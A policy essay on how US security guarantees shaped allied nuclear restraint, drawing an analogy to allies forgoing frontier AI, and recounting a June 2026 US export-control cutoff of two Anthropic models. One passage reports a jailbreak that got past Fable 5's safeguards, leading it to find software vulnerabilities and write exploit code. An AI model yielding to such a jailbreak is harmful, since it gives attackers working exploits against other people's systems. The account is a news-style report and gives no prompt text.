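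These counts do not show what the guarantees achieved, because the states that Washington protected also tended to be rich enough to afford a bomb and close enough to an enemy to want one. Political scientists have tried to separate these influences statistically. They usually record, for every country in every year since 1945, whether it had a guarantee and whether it explored, pursued or possessed nuclear weapons. They then estimate how much difference a guarantee made among countries with similar wealth and similar threats.

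*Security Guarantees and Allied Nuclear Proliferation* (Bleek and Lorber 2014) combines a large statistical analysis with a study of South Korea from the late 1960s to the mid-1980s. It finds that guarantees significantly reduced recipients' inclination to seek nuclear weapons. A statistically significant reduction is one that chance alone would be unlikely to produce, but it need not be large. Any estimate of its size would be fragile, since only ten states have ever built nuclear weapons and recoding a handful of cases could change the result.

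*Security Commitments and Nuclear Proliferation* (Reiter 2014) distinguishes between alliances, nuclear weapons stationed abroad and troops stationed abroad. Reiter's theory allows that an ally may refuse some of these. American warheads on its soil might ease a government's fear of abandonment but also increase its fear of entrapment. Lanoszka reads Reiter's results as showing that troop deployments can strengthen an alliance and curb the spread of nuclear weapons.

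The wording of the promise may matter too. Neil Narang, a political scientist at the University of California, found that states with more precise and institutionalised alliances were less likely to pursue nuclear weapons and also spent less on defence. The lower spending fits Olson and Zeckhauser's account of free-riding, and is awkward for an administration that wants both restraint and bigger defence budgets from the same allies.

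Other results are weaker. Lanoszka cites an analysis finding that a nuclear-armed protector discouraged allies from advancing a weapons programme but had little effect on whether they had one. Other researchers tested many possible causes of proliferation, using different measures of it, and found only a weak correlation with alliances.

Part of the trouble is the data, because researchers disagree about when a state has moved from exploring nuclear weapons to pursuing them, and they often rely on what leaders said afterwards. Lanoszka complains that the datasets can include Indonesia because of its leaders' statements but miss West Germany, Japan and Italy, which all sought uranium enrichment or plutonium reprocessing while deflecting international scrutiny. Leaving out those three makes guarantees look more effective than they were, since it counts allies that hedged as allies that abstained.

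A deeper problem is that Washington does not give guarantees at random. Suppose it protects twenty states next to a hostile power, and eight of them explore the bomb. Of a hundred safer states without protection, ten do. The protected states are four times as likely to explore the bomb, yet if sixteen of them would have done so without protection, the guarantee halved the number. The bias can also run the other way, because Washington may prefer to protect governments that already share its aims and would have been easier to restrain in any case. Statistical controls help only as far as researchers can measure how threatened a government felt and how much it sympathized with Washington's aims.

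Researchers can avoid some of this by asking people about hypothetical scenarios. One survey covered 110 officials and foreign-policy experts in sixteen European NATO members between November 2023 and March 2024. On a scale from 1 (strongly oppose) to 5 (strongly support), average support for their own country acquiring nuclear weapons was 1.9. It rose to 2.35 when they imagined the United States declaring that it would not defend their country or withdrawing all its troops, and to 2.18 when they imagined it threatening not to defend them unless they spent more. Both averages are still on the opposed side of the scale. Respondents answered before Trump's second term, when American abandonment was easier to regard as hypothetical.

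Security guarantees probably reduce the spread of nuclear weapons, but the statistics do not show by how much, or whether an ally gave up the bomb because it felt safe or because it feared what Washington would do. Only the records of particular decisions can help establish the reason.

### South Korea's programme

South Korea's president, Park Chung-hee, already had reason to worry in the late 1960s. North Korean commandos attacked his residence in January 1968, and the Johnson administration refused to promise automatic retaliation for another attack. Lanoszka has used American and other archives to reconstruct what followed.

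In August 1969 Richard Nixon told Park in San Francisco that the United States would not reduce its commitments, but gave no direct answer when Park asked about troops. A few months later Nixon told his national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, that it was time to halve the American force in South Korea. This followed the Nixon Doctrine, under which Washington would keep its treaties and its nuclear protection but expected allies to do more to defend themselves, much as Colby now expects of Europe.

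Washington announced in 1970 that it would withdraw one of its two infantry divisions from South Korea by June 1971, reducing the number of American troops there from about 61,000 to 40,000. South Korea had sent more than two divisions to fight in Vietnam, and Park's government had assumed this would keep the Americans in place at least until that war ended. Park called the decision a "profound shock". Vice President Spiro Agnew made matters worse in August 1970 by saying that all American troops would be gone within five years.

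That month Seoul set up two agencies to look into making nuclear weapons, and in 1972 it began a secret programme, Project 890. To get plutonium, it had to buy a suitable reactor and a plant to separate the plutonium from spent fuel. Seoul expected Washington to refuse, so it approached other suppliers. By 1974 the programme was still mostly at the planning stage, but Seoul had signed contracts with a French company for the design of the separation plant and with a Belgian one for fuel facilities. It had also arranged to import a heavy-water reactor from Canada.

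American officials noticed South Korea's nuclear weapons effort in late 1974. They had been watching nuclear sales more closely since India tested a nuclear device that May, reportedly with the help of a Canadian reactor. The Ford administration threatened to withhold American export finance for Kori 2, a planned nuclear power station, and pressed Canada, France and Belgium to hold back equipment. Ambassador Richard Sneider asked a Korean official whether his country was prepared to risk its access to American technology and finance, and its wider partnership with the United States. South Korea ratified the NPT in 1975, and France later withdrew its help with a plant for separating plutonium.

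South Korea had good reason to concede. The United States accounted for most of its trade and debt. South Korea badly wanted nuclear power because its dependence on imported energy had risen from less than 10% to more than 50% by the early 1970s. The United States dominated the market for reactors and the enriched uranium to run them. Park would have lost much of the economic growth on which his rule depended if he had built a bomb.

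Washington also eased some of the doubts about its commitment that had led South Korea to start the programme. President Gerald Ford told Park in November 1974 that US troops would stay where they were, and Kissinger blocked Pentagon plans to rearrange them. In August 1976, after North Korean soldiers killed two American officers who were cutting down a tree on the border, the United States sent a convoy backed by bombers to cut down the tree.

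It is uncertain whether Washington threatened to end the alliance. According to later accounts based on interviews, Donald Rumsfeld, the defence secretary, warned of a review of the whole relationship, and Kissinger threatened to withdraw the security commitment. Lanoszka puts more trust in a note by the British ambassador in Seoul, who recorded Sneider's account of his orders. Sneider was to tell Park that the Americans would cut off economic aid and remove their nuclear weapons from the country. Park could believe those threats, but he had less reason to believe that Washington would abandon the alliance, because doing so would have destabilised the whole region.

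The settlement held for about two years. Jimmy Carter promised in his 1976 campaign to withdraw all American troops from South Korea. In the month Carter was elected, Park reportedly told his economic adviser to develop the whole nuclear industry "without making much noise". In May 1977 Carter ordered the Pentagon to begin the withdrawal. South Korean ministers hinted in public that their country could decide for itself about nuclear weapons. Carter later gave up the withdrawal, but South Korean scientists kept breaking the inspection rules into the early 1980s.

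No document shows Park ordering a bomb because a division was leaving, so the link rests largely on timing. It is still persuasive. North Korea had been threatening the South for years, and the number of American tactical nuclear weapons in South Korea had not changed, so neither explains why the programme began when it did. In mid-1977 a Korean nuclear scientist suggested to the American ambassador that Washington could prevent a Korean bomb by extending the "nuclear umbrella policy" that Japan enjoyed. The ambassador was exasperated, since South Korea already had it. But Washington was planning to withdraw soldiers, and the scientist evidently gave a written promise little weight by comparison.

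### West Germany and the threat to leave

Chancellor Konrad Adenauer promised in 1954 that West Germany would not produce nuclear weapons, as part of the deal that ended the Allied occupation and brought the country into NATO. But within a few years, newspapers reported that President Dwight Eisenhower's administration was planning large troop withdrawals from Europe, and Bonn joined France and Italy in a short-lived project to develop the bomb.

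*Alliance Coercion and Nuclear Restraint* (Gerzhoy 2015) argues, against the usual view, that American protection alone was not enough to prevent a German bomb, and that Washington also had to threaten to withdraw that protection. A state that depends on another for its survival can never be sure of its protector's future intentions, so it will want a bomb as insurance however strong the present commitment looks. To stop it, the protector has to both threaten to leave if the ally goes ahead and promise to stay if the ally gives up the bomb. Gerzhoy expects this to work better the more the ally depends on the protector militarily.

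*The Strategic Logic of Nuclear Proliferation* (Monteiro and Debs, 2014) presents the usual view that a state seeks the bomb only when it faces a grave threat that a reliable ally does not cover. Miller (2016), in *Article Review 50*, points out that West Germany is a hard case for this view. It had as much reason as any ally to feel safe, with a formal treaty, hundreds of thousands of American soldiers on its soil, and American nuclear weapons to which its own troops had physical access. Miller objects that the United States did cover the Soviet threat to West Germany, yet Bonn was still interested in the bomb.

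In November 1961, President John F. Kennedy asked Adenauer whether he still stood by the 1954 pledge. Kennedy also told the British that the United States would consider "hauling out" of Europe if Bonn broke it, according to the National Security Archive's *The Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty and the German Nuclear Question*. That remark alone would not have coerced Bonn, since Kennedy made it to the British. But after Adenauer signed a friendship treaty in January 1963 with France, which by then had its own bomb and was openly challenging American leadership, Washington let the West Germans know that American protection was at stake. The West German parliament ratified the treaty only after adding a preamble that reaffirmed the country's ties to the United States and NATO.

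In return, the Kennedy administration promoted the Multilateral Force, a proposed NATO fleet armed with nuclear missiles that the allies would own and control jointly. According to the Wilson Center's *The Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty and the German Nuclear Question*, Kennedy told the Soviet foreign minister that one purpose was to make it harder for the Germans to press for their own nuclear weapons. When President Lyndon Johnson dropped the fleet, West Germany again showed interest in nuclear weapons. NATO then set up its Nuclear Planning Group, which let the allies see and comment on American nuclear plans.

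The last step was the NPT. Many West German conservatives feared that signing it would leave the country "defenseless" against Moscow. *German Nuclear Independence from Washington?* (Payne, 2026) reports that Franz Josef Strauss, the finance minister, feared Germany would be "boxed in". Chancellor Kurt Kiesinger never approved the treaty. Willy Brandt, who had led its supporters as foreign minister, became chancellor after the September 1969 election, and West Germany signed in November.

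That timing is the best argument against Gerzhoy. Washington had been pressing Bonn for years, but Bonn signed only when a different party took over the chancellorship. Lanoszka concludes that domestic politics explains the decision better than American coercion, and that Washington had trouble turning its economic power into German concessions. The Wilson Center's *Strategic Gossip* makes a more radical objection, that researchers have exaggerated West Germany's ambitions. They treated joint projects with allies as evidence that it wanted an independent bomb, and combined its intentions from the 1950s with a nuclear industry it did not have until a decade later. If so, the United States gets credit for stopping West Germany from building a bomb it was unlikely to build anyway.

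Both sides may be right about different decisions. American pressure and reassurance seem to have closed off the practical routes to a bomb by the mid-1960s, but the legal promise never to build one could come only later, from a government willing to make it. Gerzhoy's evidence is strong enough to show that the threat of losing protection did much to close off those routes, but it is less convincing as an explanation of the promise.

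### Doubt and dependence

Doubts about the United States gave both allies a reason to want nuclear weapons, but their dependence on it then let Washington stop them. A threat to leave ought to confirm an ally's fear of abandonment, so Lanoszka asks how it could persuade an ally to stop seeking the bomb when that fear is why it wants one.

Gerzhoy answers that the threat came with an assurance. An ally that complied could expect to keep its protection, so it had more to lose by continuing its nuclear programme than by stopping. Korda (2018) reaches a similar view from the historical record, finding that threats alone or guarantees alone tend to encourage hedging. Combining them works only if the ally believes that compliance will settle the matter. A government that has met one demand and immediately received another, as several allies have over defence spending and tariffs, will find the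 assurance harder to believe.

South Korea's case suggests that Washington can have leverage over an ally that doubts its security guarantee. Park could doubt the US military commitment and still depend on American uranium. Lanoszka therefore argues that Washington's best leverage was economic and technological. But it worked only because the programme was young and South Korea was poor. Lanoszka also shows that Seoul was willing to risk its economy when it thought the Americans were leaving, which is why it started the programme.

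Miller asks why allies did not foresee US pressure and decide that there was no point in starting a nuclear program. Miller argues that West Germany did not foresee it because Washington had no reputation for enforcing nuclear restraint until the 1970s. Allies today know that Washington also pressed South Korea and Taiwan to stop, though Lanoszka notes that it did so quietly and that Taiwan evaded many of its efforts.

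The most useful point for a future bargain is Lanoszka's argument that it is easier to keep an ally from starting a nuclear programme than to make it stop. The protector can prevent a programme mainly by keeping its troops in place and avoiding surprises. Ending one requires the protector to repair a promise that the ally already regards as broken, usually while the circumstances that broke it, such as an unpopular war or a new strategy, still apply. An ally that has already built up scientists, contracts and political backers can also restart its programme quietly, as South Korea apparently did during Carter's presidency.

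Japan is a more complicated case. It signed the NPT in 1970, just as Nixon was pulling American forces back from Asia. Junichi Fukuda, a researcher at Tokyo's Sasakawa Peace Foundation, told Schneider that the two governments did not use the term "nuclear umbrella" until 1975. He attributes Japan's signature to the easing of tension between Washington and Moscow, which made the weakness of American protection matter less. In Lanoszka's account, Japan was less trusting, and China's first nuclear test in 1964 and the American failure in Vietnam led it to give priority to uranium centrifuges. Japan ratified the treaty only in 1976, after securing an inspection agreement it could accept, and it kept much of the technology for making a bomb.

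### The nuclear debate in 2026

*"Friendly" Nuclear Proliferation and its Discontents* (Dalton, 2026) lists Germany, Japan, Poland, South Korea, Sweden and Ukraine as friendly states where people are publicly debating nuclear weapons. All but Ukraine are American treaty allies. Dalton thinks such talk is now too common to dismiss as hand-wringing or a bargaining tactic, as observers once could.

South Korea has gone furthest. President Yoon Suk-yeol said in January 2023 that his country could build nuclear weapons, and three months later he and Joe Biden issued the Washington Declaration. Seoul recommitted itself to the NPT, and Washington promised to tell it more about American nuclear planning and give it more say. The declaration explicitly traded restraint for reassurance, and it calmed the debate over nuclear weapons without ending it. The November 2025 fact sheet endorsed a process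 towards civilian uranium enrichment and reprocessing in South Korea, which Washington had spent decades preventing. Seoul could use the same technology to move closer to a bomb without deciding to build one.

In Japan, discussing whether to build nuclear weapons is still close to taboo. Fukuda could imagine Japan building them if it lost confidence in American protection, or if South Korea built them first. Poland has asked to join the arrangement under which some NATO members host American nuclear weapons and would deliver them in a war. It seems to want a stronger American commitment rather than to do without one.

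Germany has looked to France and Britain. In March 2026 the French president, Emmanuel Macron, announced a policy of "forward deterrence" (van Hooft, *Nonproliferation and strategic stability as US extended nuclear deterrence erodes*, 2026). France will enlarge its arsenal, integrate it with long-range conventional weapons and hold exercises with several allies. France, Britain and Germany are also coordinating on deterrence in pairs.

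France will find extended deterrence no easier than the United States does. It has the advantage of being on the same continent as the allies it would protect, but its arsenal is much smaller and its president alone decides whether to use it. France also elects a new president in April 2027, so a Polish minister who worries about American elections now has to worry about a French one as well.

Van Hooft does not expect several states to rush to build nuclear weapons, which would be hard to do undetected, but thinks more of them will hedge by making specific technical preparations. So far the clearest result of their doubts about US commitments is a build-up of long-range precision conventional missiles. These missiles could later carry nuclear warheads, so buying them also shortens the path to a nuclear weapon.

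Dalton explains that an ally might hesitate to build a bomb because development takes several years, during which enemies, allies and domestic opponents can try to stop it by sabotage, sanctions or air strikes. Dalton thinks the danger would ease only once the state had perhaps a hundred weapons that could survive an attack. Allies may therefore wait for the 2028 American election before deciding.

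Some analysts in Washington now ask whether the United States should let its allies acquire nuclear weapons. For *Friendly Proliferation*, Chevreuil (2026) interviewed 42 experts at American think tanks and universities, and 40 said the idea came up in their circles. Of these, 21 said people there viewed it negatively, 15 described views as mixed or increasingly positive, and 4 described them as clearly positive. The experts were giving their impressions of a debate outside government, not voting for a policy. Specialists in nuclear weapons were mostly opposed, while experts on grand strategy and particular regions were more curious, and some of them want allies to take over burdens that the American military now carries.

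Before he took office, Colby argued that containing China might sometimes matter more than preventing the spread of nuclear weapons. As a Pentagon official, he has said that the United States would "strenuously oppose" their spread, particularly in Europe. Allies have reason to wonder which view would prevail. Trump suggested in 2016 that Japanese and South Korean nuclear weapons might be inevitable and even useful.

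Dalton argues that Washington would regret allowing allies to have nuclear weapons. An ally with its own bomb might take more risks and still expect American help, and it would keep the weapons even if it stopped being friendly. Pakistan is a warning, because the United States overlooked its nuclear programme in the 1980s to get help against the Soviet Union in Afghanistan, and Pakistani technology later reached North Korea, Iran and Libya.

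Chevreuil also notes, as William Foster, the head of the American arms control agency, did in 1965, that an ally able to defend itself with nuclear weapons has less reason to listen to Washington on anything else. If South Korea or Germany built a bomb because it no longer trusted the United States, American protection would also become a much weaker inducement for it to give up frontier AI.

### How far the comparison with AI holds

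Washington's control over supplies is the closest parallel. South Korea could not build its bomb without foreign reactors and reprocessing technology, and an ally could not train frontier models without chips that depend on a few countries. In both cases Washington needs other suppliers to withhold them too, and France yielded to Washington over South Korea only after some wrangling. Park could hardly turn to the Soviet Union or China for uranium, but an ally that loses access to American AI today can at least start from foreign models whose weights are public.

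The comparison is weakest on commercial value. In 1975 Washington could threaten South Korea's plans for nuclear power, which its growing economy needed, to stop a weapons programme that only cost money. Seoul gave up the weapons programme and went on building power stations. With AI, the dangerous technology and the useful one are largely the same. An ally that agreed not to train a frontier model would give up a product that its companies would have sold and its factories, hospitals and armed forces would have used. Washington could offer access to American models as the equivalent of civilian reactors, but the ally would then be paying for models when it might have sold its own.

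An independent frontier AI programme would also be a poorer substitute for American protection than a bomb. A small nuclear arsenal can deter a much larger one, because even a few warheads can destroy cities. The fifth-best AI would give a country no obvious equivalent deterrent, and it would not replace American soldiers or satellites. Fear of abandonment therefore gives an ally a more direct reason to want nuclear weapons than to want frontier AI. Its strongest reasons to want frontier AI are probably the economic benefits and the fear that a foreign supplier might cut it off, and a security guarantee would not remove either.

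Inspection is also harder for AI. Nuclear inspectors can measure plutonium and enriched uranium, which have few legitimate uses outside reactors and laboratories, and compare the amounts with what a state has declared. Even so, South Korea admitted in 2004 that its scientists had secretly separated a little plutonium in 1982 and enriched a little uranium in 2000. Large data centres are fairly easy to find, since they use a great deal of power and contain thousands of traceable chips, but it is difficult to tell from outside whether they are training a prohibited model or serving customers. A research ban would be even harder to check. An ally that had secretly trained a model could also keep a copy on a few storage drives.

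A laboratory that stopped frontier work but kept its chips, electricity and staff could train a large model in months, far faster than a country could build a nuclear arsenal. Washington would therefore have less warning if an ally changed its mind. The ally might also find a promise to forgo frontier AI easier to make because it could reverse that decision.

But a paused AI program falls behind faster than a paused nuclear one. A bomb design from the 1970s would still work, and a country with stored plutonium and competent engineers can wait decades before using it. Chips go out of date within a few years, and researchers who stop working at the frontier lose touch with it. An ally that resumed after five years could quickly train a model better than the one it had abandoned, yet still be far behind the leader. The pause would do little harm if the ally only wanted a good model of its own,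 but if it wanted to compete with American companies, it might never catch up.

Lanoszka's advice to act early is hard to follow for the same reason. Companies in France, Japan and South Korea already train large models with government support, so Washington would be asking some allies to give up or limit existing programmes. It could still intervene before they reached the frontier, as it did with South Korea when Project 890 was mostly a plan. But these programmes are public, legal and popular with investors, and their supporters could object openly, unlike Park's nuclear scientists, who had to hide their objections.

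Japan may be the most useful example for designing a bargain. It renounced nuclear weapons under the NPT but could keep a skilled workforce and, under inspection, enrich uranium and reprocess plutonium, so it never had to rely entirely on America's promise to defend it. An equivalent AI agreement would let an ally keep its data centres and researchers and train models up to an agreed limit. If an agreement also prohibited these, the ally would have to trust Washington more than Japan had to under the NPT.

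## The June 2026 cut-off of allied access to American AI models

An ally that agreed to forgo frontier AI would have no fallback at the frontier comparable to the enrichment technology that Japan kept. Its banks, hospitals and armed forces would depend on models trained by foreign companies. In June 2026 the US government interrupted the supply of two of the best American models for eighteen days without warning its allies. Washington had never promised anyone access to them, so it broke no commitment, but allied governments learned how quickly access could end.

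### Access and protection

A security guarantee requires a president to act in the rare event that an ally is attacked. Assured access, the promise that an ally can keep using foreign models or chips, would mostly require him to do nothing, but he would have to keep to that every day the agreement lasted, even when an official brought him an alarming report about a model that foreigners were using.

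An ally's access to American AI also depends on private companies. The president commands American troops, but Anthropic and OpenAI, two of the leading American developers, normally choose which customers and countries to serve, and either could drop a country for commercial reasons. Washington can stop such a company from selling abroad more easily than it can make the company sell, so a promise that bound only the government would leave the ally exposed to the companies' decisions.

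The promise would also have to specify which models it covered, because an ally with last year's model could still struggle to defend its power grid against attackers using this year's. Most customers use a model over the internet while it runs on the supplier's servers, so they lose it when access ends, whereas a country whose chip deliveries stop can still use the chips it has.

A defence treaty with the United States does not guarantee access to American AI models. Britain, Canada and France were American treaty allies in June 2026, but the order applied the same licence requirement to their citizens as to Russians.

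### What allies had before the order

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos on 7 April 2026 but did not release the model to the public because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Instead, under a programme called Project Glasswing, the company let chosen organisations use it to find and repair flaws in their own systems. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), about 50 initial partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by early June. On 2 June the company extended the programme, subject to its security requirements, to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, including power, water and healthcare providers.

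Allied governments had less access. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *US control of frontier AI looms over NATO summit* that only a few countries, including Britain, could evaluate the model at first. The European Union wanted access for its cybersecurity agency, ENISA, and Anthropic made an offer in late May, but they argued over the terms for months. Anthropic chose its partners after working closely with the US government, and no ally had a right to be chosen.

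On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of a newer model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards against misuse, and anyone could use it. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small number of Glasswing partners received it.

### From the order to its withdrawal

Three days later, at 5:21 p.m. on a Friday, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department. It required a licence before any foreign national, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, could use either model inside or outside the United States. Anthropic could not reliably check customers' nationality in real time, so it shut both models off for everyone, including Americans. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) told customers that its other models would keep running.

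The letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later traced it to a report by Amazon researchers who had found a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets past a model's safeguards. The jailbreak led Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. If the technique had worked more widely, hostile governments and criminals could have obtained much of Mythos 5's ability from a publicly available model.

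Anthropic replied that the jailbreak gave access to no special capabilities. When it gave the same tasks to weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, they found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tested could write the same demonstration. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but some of the officials involved also came to regard the document behind the alarm as misleading, according to a New York Times report cited in Christakis's *The Anthropic episode*. The danger was probably smaller than officials believed on the Friday evening, though their worry may still have been sincere.

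| Date in 2026 | What Washington required | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 June | No licence | Anyone | A small number of Glasswing partners |
| 12 June | A licence for every foreign national | Nobody | Nobody |
| 26 June | As before, with exemptions for Mythos 5 | Nobody | A set of US organisations |
| 30 June | No licence | Anyone, from 1 July | Approved US organisations, with talks on expanding access |

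Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick lifted the controls after Anthropic agreed, among other things, to look for security risks and deal with them, DW reported. Anthropic also trained a new filter that blocked the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases but also refused more harmless requests. It offered American officials earlier access to future models, quicker warning of jailbreaks and computing power for their own tests. Washington and Anthropic settled these terms without allied governments.

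### How one letter reached every foreign user

Lutnick used an "is-informed" letter, a private notice that a company now needs a licence for particular exports. Commerce has used such letters fairly regularly to stop American firms from selling chips and chip-making equipment to specific Chinese customers, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*. The letters let officials act quickly, without publishing a rule. The letter to Anthropic was unprecedented in its breadth, covering all foreign nationals everywhere.

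Commerce relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and on a regulation covering exports that might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. The regulation is an odd basis for barring civilians in allied countries such as Canada, and the Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that Commerce did not explain which military-intelligence uses it had in mind.

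The order also depended on two claims the department had not made before, as the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains. The first was that export law can cover an AI model itself, not only its weights or source code, and the second was that letting a foreigner use a model over the internet counts as exporting it. In three published opinions between 2009 and 2014, Commerce had said that letting foreigners use cloud software was not an export, so long as no technology or source code was transferred. Congress was still considering a bill to give the department power over remote access.

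Fable 5 users see the model's answers but not its weights. Commerce could respond that a rival can ask a model many questions and train its own model on the answers, a method called distillation. The Harvard essay argues that this response is unconvincing, because the rules on releasing technology to foreigners inside the United States already exclude compiled programs, even though skilled engineers can recover source code from them.

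An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, and Commerce lifted the controls a week later. Allies can take only mild comfort from the weakness of the legal argument, because a similar letter would take effect on the day it arrived, even if a court eventually ruled against it.

Whether or not it was lawful, the order seems to have singled out foreigners because officials had no clear power to stop Americans from using an American model at home. Christakis, a law professor in Grenoble, cites press reports that the government first asked Anthropic to withdraw the models from everybody within about ninety minutes. Export control was the strongest tool officials had, and it inevitably distinguishes foreigners from Americans. In the 1990s, Washington likewise restricted exports of strong encryption that Americans could use freely.

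This is the most plausible explanation for the wording. It also means officials were prepared to bar every ally's citizens as a side effect of solving a different problem. The rule made little sense as a security filter, since it required a licence for a French engineer protecting a hospital network but not for an American criminal.

### Trusted partners and the powers Washington kept

On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter, which exempted certain "trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign staff from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. The partners whose access Anthropic announced were American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure. Access therefore extended to a French engineer at one of these organisations but not to a French power company.

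The third letter, four days later, ended the licence requirement. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes the letter, which covers exports, re-exports and transfers of both models. Anthropic still gave Mythos 5 only to approved American organisations at first. It wrote that it was coordinating with the government on adding foreign ones, so foreign companies were evidently waiting for an approval that the law no longer required.

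OpenAI's experience was similar. On the same day as the second letter, it complied with a government request to release a new model to a small group of partners, whose names it had shared with the government. The government issued no public order against OpenAI. Frontier developers need Washington's goodwill for contracts, permits and much else, so a request may be enough. An ally that watched only for new export rules would miss this kind of control.

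Commerce also retains the formal power to cut off access, and Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* reported after the controls ended that the department could do so again when it saw fit. Nothing in the episode would prevent it from sending a letter to Google or OpenAI next time. Mayer Brown suggests that the department could instead publish a general control based on what a model can do, which would at least let companies and allies know in advance which models were covered.

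### How allied politicians responded

Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney gave the most measured response, speaking in Ireland on his way to the summit of the Group of Seven (G7) rich democracies. "Nobody has done anything wrong in the situation," he said, but he added that it would be wrong to accept it and fail to diversify. Gillies and Ma (2026), in *Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney warns U.S. restrictions on new Anthropic AI*, connect this to his plan to double Canada's non-US exports. Carney took much the same view of American AI as of the American market, that Canada should keep using it but not rely on it alone.

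European legislators were angrier. *The suspension of access to Anthropic's frontier AI models* (Aziz-Rohlje, 2026) reports a warning from Bart Groothuis, a Dutch member of the European Parliament, that Europe needed its own models or faced "digital colonization". His French colleague Christophe Grudler called the American power to cut off access a "kill-switch" and wanted billions of euros for European AI. French politicians from Jean-Luc Mélenchon on the left to Jordan Bardella on the nationalist right drew much the same lesson, though several of them were likely candidates in the 2027 presidential election and had a strong incentive to sound alarmed.

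The British reaction had more to do with defence. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, believes the best models now determine who wins in drone warfare and cybersecurity, according to Nolan (2026) in *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble*. If he is right, access to AI is becoming part of military protection, and an ally could host American soldiers but lack the software to fight beside them.

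In South Korea, officials focused on the lack of warning. *US Mythos restrictions unsettle AI safety institutes, South Korean official says* (Yoo, 2026) reports that delegates from national AI safety institutes meeting in Seoul asked for earlier access to the relevant American information before Washington took similar action again. Washington could grant this without giving up any power to act. A few hours' notice would not have preserved access to Fable 5, but a bank in Seoul could have moved its work to another model before the weekend.

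Some experts questioned the rush to compete. Sandra Wachter of the University of Oxford told Nolan that Europe should develop smaller, more efficient models and cooperate with like-minded countries. She doubted that matching the leading American models was worth the cost if they were only a few percentage points better. If she is right, an ally would give up less by forgoing frontier AI. Her argument is less persuasive for cybersecurity, where a defender with a slightly weaker model may miss the one flaw that an attacker finds.

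### The G7 talks

The G7 leaders met at Evian, France, three days after the order. At the opening dinner on 15 June, representatives of several countries discussed wider access with American officials, mainly Lutnick. Arab News' *G7 leaders discuss ‘trusted partners’ access to cutting-edge US AI models* (2026), a Reuters report based on diplomatic sources, describes a plan to let selected "trusted partners", which could have been countries or companies, use advanced American models.

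Lutnick's letter of 26 June approved companies one at a time, and the partners whose access Anthropic announced were all American. This approach let Washington keep the choice of who received the model, and it could reward some firms in an allied country while refusing others. If Washington had instead trusted a country as a whole, that country's government could presumably have decided which hospitals and agencies needed the model.

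Chancellor Friedrich Merz hoped for close coordination with Washington and thought the technology should be available to all countries, according to The National's *G7 pitches trusted partnership to AI chiefs* (2026). He also said that Europe had to catch up. A White House official promised only an open line of communication. The G7 leaders agreed on nothing specific about access, and TNW's *G7 leaders weigh a ‘trusted partners’ route to America’s top AI models* called the trusted-partner scheme an idea floated over dinner. At NATO's Ankara summit three weeks later, the subject was discussed mostly outside the formal sessions.

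### Pax Silica without a guarantee

On 25 June, while both models were still unavailable to Europeans, the European Commission signed the Pax Silica declaration on behalf of the EU. Pax Silica is an American-led initiative to secure AI supply chains, from critical minerals to chips, and to reduce dependence on China. Japan, South Korea, Britain, Israel and India had already joined. Germany, the Netherlands and Greece joined in their own right (SEMI Europe, *June EU Policy Brief*, 2026).

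The EU's main request was for guaranteed access to advanced American chips and models. *Washington Could Defuse Europe's "Kill Switch" Fears* (Reiners, 2026), an article for the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), a Washington think tank, reports that Roberto Viola, the Commission's most senior digital official, travelled to Washington for the signing and returned without even an informal promise of access. In return for France dropping its objections, American officials did give informal guarantees that members would not have to copy US export controls, such as those on chip-making machines from the Dutch company ASML.

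Agence Europe's *EU member states set to authorise Commission* reports that the Commission was joining on the understanding that the EU-US joint statement of August 2025 guaranteed access to advanced semiconductors, and that it would ask Washington to confirm this. Even on the Commission's reading, the guarantee did not extend to models, so Europe could have bought all the American AI chips the statement envisaged and still lost Fable 5 on 12 June.

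Pax Silica is not legally binding, so the EU gave up little by signing. It also had reasons to join unrelated to Anthropic, including China's hold on critical minerals. But the decision shows that allies can doubt the United States and still cooperate with it. European governments had just seen the Americans cut off access and had failed to get a promise that it would not happen again, yet they joined because they needed the partnership. A.J. Bhadelia of the Canadian AI company Cohere told Axios that governments would work with the American system where they could and "build around what we can't."

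### Sovereign AI as a hedge

Sovereign AI means models, computing power and data that a country controls itself. For a treaty ally that still buys American models, it is a hedge. Few governments aim to do without foreign technology entirely. According to figures Nolan collects, the EU gets more than 80% of its technology from outside, and the United States and China together control about 90% of the world's AI computing infrastructure.

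The largest European plan predates the cut-off. On 3 June 2026 the Commission published a Technological Sovereignty Package covering chips, cloud computing, AI and open-source software. It sets a target of about €422 billion of investment over ten years and aims to triple the EU's data-centre capacity within five to seven years. The money was not yet available, and the Commission had not settled who would provide it. It said it would consult member states and the European Investment Bank. SEMI Europe, which represents the chip industry, noted the same month that EU governments and the Parliament were making slow progress on the next EU budget.

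The proposed rules are milder than their name suggests. Only about a tenth of public cloud contracts would have a strong requirement for European control, and suppliers from anywhere could compete for the rest. Cristina Caffarra, an economist who heads a campaign for European technology, called the package "very feeble" and blamed American pressure for weakening it.

Some governments had committed money to domestic AI before June 2026. Canada's 2024 budget set aside C$2 billion for domestic AI computing. Britain created a Sovereign AI Unit in 2025 with up to £500 million. South Korea chose five teams in August 2025 to build national models with state-funded chips and data. The cut-off cannot have caused these programmes, but it made them easier to defend.

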